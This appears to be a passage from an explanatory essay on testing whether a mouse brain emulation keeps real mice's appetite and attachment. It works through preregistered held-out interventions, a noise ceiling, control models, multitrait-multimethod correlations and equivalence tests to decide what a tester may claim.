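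She also has to decide how much error to accept. A change of 8 seconds a minute at either end would affect her choice of feeding schedule, so she sets the margin at 4 seconds. An emulation that is wrong by less than that cannot make a change of 8 look like no change, or no change look like a change of 8.

### Registering predictions and holding back interventions

The company may train its emulation on mice that have gone up to 12 hours without food and up to 12 hours alone. The director holds back six other interventions:

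- **A day without food** and **illness after eating the pellets** should change appetite only.
- **Two days alone** and **a stranger in place of the cagemate** should change behavior toward the companion only.
- **Bright light over the arena** should reduce time at both ends, because mice avoid it.
- **Moving the home cage to another shelf** should change nothing, so it can expose an emulation that reacts to everything.

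Before testing any mice, she gives a written plan to someone outside both organizations. It contains these predictions, the margin, the number of animals and what she could claim from each pattern of results. The company hands over one frozen copy of the emulation, even if it trained twenty. The emulation must have the parts the tests act on, such as an internal state that changes with hunger.

If a day without food makes real mice cling to their cagemates, a good emulation should cling too, even if the director predicted otherwise. The test compares the emulation with real mice, and her written predictions show how well she understood the disposition beforehand.

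### Measuring the noise ceiling

The director tests 48 mice in her own laboratory, and a second laboratory tests another 48, taking one mouse from each pair. Every mouse goes through all six interventions with a week's rest between them. The order varies, except that illness always comes last because a mouse may keep its aversion to the pellets. For each intervention, the laboratories calculate how much the time mice spend at each end changes from its usual level.

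A day without food raises the time mice spend at the food by 12 seconds a minute in the first laboratory and by 10 in the second. If the director had used the second laboratory's mice to predict her own, she would have been wrong by 2 seconds. Six interventions and two ends of the arena give her 12 such errors, and their average, 1.42 seconds, is the noise ceiling.

A footnote in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes an early version of this idea, a "softer" kind of emulation whose error is smaller than the noise within the original brain. For an emulation of a population, the differences between groups of animals matter more than this noise.

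### Running the emulations and their controls

A competitor has also offered an emulation, so the director tests both, labeled X and Y. She runs each 5,000 times per intervention in a virtual copy of the arena, along with two controls.

The movement-only imitator learned from the same recordings but receives no information about hunger, food or companions. If its syllable usage matches that of real mice as closely as X's does, it would look like a convincing mouse to anyone watching. The scrambled network is X with its internal connections shuffled and a newly trained output layer. If it predicts the effects of the interventions as well as X does, X's predictions don't depend on its particular connections.

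The whole plan is also worth trying on a toy mouse, a short program in which hunger drives food seeking and nothing depends on company. The tests should show an appetite but no attachment, and if they show both, the plan is flawed. The Carboncopies Foundation uses this approach in its Brain Emulation Challenge, which gives researchers data from artificial brains with known wiring so they can see where their reconstruction methods fail.

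### Telling two dispositions from one activity level

An emulation that only becomes more active can appear both hungrier and more attached. The standard way to detect this comes from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They point out that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, so a single test cannot separate the two. Researchers can separate them with a table of correlations that covers at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

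Campbell and Fiske studied people and animals that differed from one another, but copies of an emulation start out identical, so the director has to create differences. Before the held-out interventions, she randomly assigns each of the 96 mice and each emulation run a number of hours without food and, separately, a number of hours alone, both between 0 and 12. Hunger and isolation then vary independently. Each mouse and each run takes all four tests, then repeats them on another day.

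Here are the correlations for emulation X. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with its own repeat.

| Emulation X | Food, presses | Companion, presses | Food, time | Companion, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, presses | (0.90) | | | |
| Companion, presses | 0.22 | (0.87) | | |
| Food, time | **0.68** | 0.06 | (0.84) | |
| Companion, time | 0.03 | **0.61** | −0.15 | (0.82) |

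The bold numbers compare two measures of the same disposition. Campbell and Fiske would check four things:

1. The bold correlations should be clearly above zero. They are 0.68 and 0.61.
2. They should be higher than the correlations between different dispositions measured in different ways, which are 0.06 and 0.03.
3. They should be higher than the correlations between different dispositions measured in the same way, which are 0.22 and −0.15. (The second is slightly negative because a mouse can't be at both ends of the arena at once.)
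4. The dispositions should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used. This needs at least three dispositions, so it doesn't apply here.

X passes the three checks that apply. Y does not:

| Emulation Y | Food, presses | Companion, presses | Food, time | Companion, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, presses | (0.92) | | | |
| Companion, presses | 0.88 | (0.91) | | |
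| Food, time | **0.74** | 0.75 | (0.88) | |
| Companion, time | 0.73 | **0.74** | 0.82 | (0.87) |

Y has a single activity level, which rises after missed meals or time alone and sends it out of the nest to every lever and both ends of the arena. Its presses for food therefore predict its time with the companion (0.73) almost as well as they predict its time at the food (0.74), and its presses for food and for the companion agree with each other about as closely as each agrees with its own repeat. A tester who checked only whether the two measures of appetite agreed would prefer Y, because its bold numbers are higher than X's.

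Real rats have produced the same pattern. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed data from a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as high as their reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.92, so the wheel was mostly measuring how much a rat ran. Hunger in the wheel correlated with hunger in the box at only 0.48. Thirst in the wheel correlated with thirst in the box at 0.33, slightly lower than its correlation of 0.35 with hunger in the box.

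Such failures were common. In most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined, the method affected the scores more than the trait did. The director should therefore make the same table for her 96 real mice before she judges any emulation. If the two measures of attachment don't agree in the real mice, one or both may be poor measures, or attachment may not be a single disposition. The male voles that huddled with their partners but worked about as hard to reach a stranger as to reach their partners might be an example of this. Suppose her table looks much like X's, with 0.64 and 0.57 in bold.

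Even then, the table shows only that X's interest in its companion differs from its appetite. Campbell and Fiske warn that nobody can show that a trait differs from every other trait. In their example, it would be easy to distinguish social poise from an interest in art, but a researcher should also distinguish it from leadership. Similarly, attachment to a cagemate is easy to distinguish from hunger but much harder to distinguish from a general liking for company, which is why the test includes a stranger.

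### When a difference is small enough

After a day without food, real mice spend 12 more seconds per minute at the food and X spends 10 more, a difference of −2 seconds. The director needs to know whether this is close enough.

Suppose she had tested only 24 mice and run the emulation 24 times. If the changes have a standard deviation of 6.2 seconds, the standard error of the difference is 6.2 × √(1/24 + 1/24), or 1.79 seconds. The difference would be far from statistically significant, and the company might announce that X responds to hunger just as mice do. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often make this mistake of treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no difference.

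An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule that out in both directions. With a difference *d* and a margin of 4, this takes two one-sided tests:

*t*₁ = (*d* + 4) / standard error,  *t*₂ = (*d* − 4) / standard error

To pass at the usual 5% level with this many animals, *t*₁ must be above 1.68 and *t*₂ below −1.68. *t*₂ is −6/1.79, or −3.35, so the data rule out X overreacting to hunger by 4 seconds or more. But *t*₁ is 2/1.79, or 1.12, so X may still underreact by 4 seconds or more.

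The 90% confidence interval, which runs from −5 to +1, is a simpler way to reach the same answer. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate. X passes only if the whole interval lies between −4 and +4. The interval includes zero and extends below −4, so the director has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls such a result inconclusive. It also recommends setting the margin in raw units, such as seconds, because a margin in standard deviations depends on the sample's variability.

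With the 48 mice and 5,000 runs that she actually used, the standard error is 0.90 and the interval runs from −3.5 to −0.5, so X passes. The difference is now also statistically significant, because even the 95% interval excludes zero. X responds to hunger slightly less than mice do, but the difference is too small to affect her decisions.

The number of mice matters even more because X has to pass for every intervention. Suppose an emulation's true effects on time at the food were exactly right for all six. With 24 mice and thousands of runs, it would have about an 85% chance of passing each test, but only about a 37% chance of passing all six if the results were independent. With 48 mice, these chances rise to about 99% and 97%. The director has to choose the number of mice beforehand, because if she kept adding mice until the interval fitted inside the margin, she would pass bad emulations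 too often.

### Scoring the six interventions

The table gives the change in time at the food, then the change in time beside the companion, in seconds a minute.

| Intervention | Mice, first laboratory | Mice, second laboratory | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day without food | +12, −1 | +10, −2 | +10, −1 | +11, +9 |
| Illness after the pellets | −9, 0 | −7, −1 | −8, −1 | −7, −7 |
| Two days alone | +1, +10 | 0, +8 | +2, +8 | +8, +9 |
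| Stranger replaces cagemate | 0, −7 | +1, −5 | 0, −1 | +1, +1 |
| Bright light | −6, −5 | −8, −6 | −5, −5 | −6, −6 |
| Cage moved to another shelf | 0, +1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | +5, +5 |

Let *E* be a model's average error in predicting the first laboratory's 12 effects. The intervention-profile score puts this error on a scale between two reference points:

score = (*E*₀ − *E*) / (*E*₀ − *E*ₘ)

*E*₀, the error of a model that ignores every intervention, is 4.33 seconds here, and such a model scores 0. *E*ₘ, the error of the second group of real mice, is 1.42 seconds, and a model that predicts as well as they do scores 1.

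The director also counts two kinds of mistake, missed effects and spurious effects. The first laboratory's mice changed by at least 4 seconds in six cases and by less than that in the other six. A model misses an effect if the mice changed by at least 4 seconds and the model did not change by at least 4 seconds in the same direction. An effect is spurious if the model changed by at least 4 seconds and the mice did not.

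| | Average error | Score | Missed, of 6 | Spurious, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, second laboratory | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 3.92 | 0.14 | 1 | 5 |
| Movement-only imitator | 4.33 | 0.00 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrambled network | 4.83 | −0.17 | 5 | 2 |

Y shows as many real effects as X, and only its spurious effects reveal the problem. It also seeks company after missing a meal and food after being alone. The imitator moves like a mouse but reacts to nothing. The scrambled network does no better than the imitator, so X's success depends on what it learned.

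X scores above 1 because its averages come from thousands of runs and contain almost no chance variation, while the second laboratory's come from 48 animals. The score doesn't mean that X behaves more like a mouse than real mice do. It also hides a serious failure. When a stranger replaces the cagemate, real mice spend 7 fewer seconds a minute beside the companion, and X spends 1 fewer. The interval for this 6-second difference runs from 4.5 to 7.5, entirely outside the margin. X gets the other five companion effects nearly right, so scoring the companion effects alone still gives 0.88. Each effect that the disposition depends on therefore has to be checked separately.

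Before she blames X, the director should confirm that it could tell the two virtual companions apart. If a programming error gave them the same scent, X could not show a preference, and its attachment is untested. If the scents were different, X wants company but has no preference between the two companions.

### How published criteria would judge X

The proposal closest to this plan is by Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They define fidelity as how well a model's behavior corresponds to the original's, and would measure it by comparing profiles of scores across a large set of tests. The aim is to match the original's scores, even low ones, so an emulation of a person with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They would check whether each test gives consistent results, for instance by comparing its two halves, and whether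 tests of the same ability agree. They would also compare the emulation with altered versions of itself, much as the director uses a scrambled network.

Linssen and Koene mostly suggest behavioral tests of what a person can do in ordinary conditions, such as solving a maze or remembering a figure. A model trained on behavior could match all of those abilities and still respond wrongly to hunger or loss. This is less of a worry for the emulations they have in mind, which would be built from brain scans, because that is a separate reason to expect the original's mechanisms to be shared. They accept that even a comprehensive set of tests is "necessary, but not sufficient", and they leave open which scores are good enough. An equivalence margin defines which scores are good enough, but only for one purpose at a time.

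The Carboncopies Foundation, where both of them work, says there is no consensus yet on a full list of success criteria. It asks, among other things, whether a virtual fly has a real fly's internal compass, whether it changes between states as a real fly does, and whether it carries a particular individual's memories. If not, the foundation would call it a generic model, not an upload. X would be a generic model by this standard, because it has no individual's memories and the director tested how its behavior changes with its state but not its internal dynamics. X is therefore unsuitable for continuing the life of a beloved pet, though it could still be suitable for choosing feeding schedules.

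Zanichelli and colleagues also say that the field lacks standard criteria, and they call for tests that include embodied behavior and responses to controlled disturbances. They count a model as a "minimal brain emulation" if it has enough biological detail, such as an accurate wiring diagram and many cell types, and they treat the accuracy of its predictions as a separate question. X could predict mouse behavior well without any of that detail, and a model with all of it could still mispredict how hunger affects behavior.

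The director's plan is narrower than some of these proposals. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating a species requires the full range of its typical behavior and learning, but she tested only two dispositions. Her only test of learning is the illness, whereas Mineault and colleagues would also test how a virtual animal learns, including whether one task interferes with another and whether the order of training matters.

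### What the director can claim

X's effects on time at the food are within the margin for all six interventions in the first laboratory. If the lever presses, which have their own margin, give the same result, she can say that X keeps the appetite of these mice, in her laboratory, for up to a day without food and under the other conditions she tried. She can't yet extend this to the second laboratory, because under bright light X differs from the mice there by 3 seconds, with an interval that reaches 4.5 seconds. She also can't say anything about three days without food, or about a mouse that has to pass a cat to eat.

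She has to reject the claim about attachment. The company can retrain X, but it has now seen how real mice respond to the stranger, so the next test of attachment needs new interventions. For example, she could reunite a mouse with a former cagemate after a month apart.

| Pattern of results | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|
| The model's syllables match those of real mice, but it reacts to no intervention or nobody has tried one | "It moves like a mouse." |
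| It matches the effects of interventions in its training data but not of held-out ones | "It reproduces the effects it has seen." |
| All its measures rise and fall together, and it shows many spurious effects | "It becomes more or less active when conditions change." |
| The scrambled network predicts the effects equally well | Nothing about what the model learned, because the test was too easy |
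| The interval for an important effect lies partly inside the margin and partly outside | Nothing yet about that effect; a larger test might settle it |
| Held-out effects are equivalent for one measure but not the other | "It reproduces this behavior," such as time spent at the food |
| It seeks a companion more after time alone but treats a stranger like its cagemate | "It seeks company," but not "it is attached to its cagemate" |
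| Every effect that the disposition depends on is equivalent for both measures, there are no spurious effects, and both controls fail | "It keeps this disposition within this range of conditions." |
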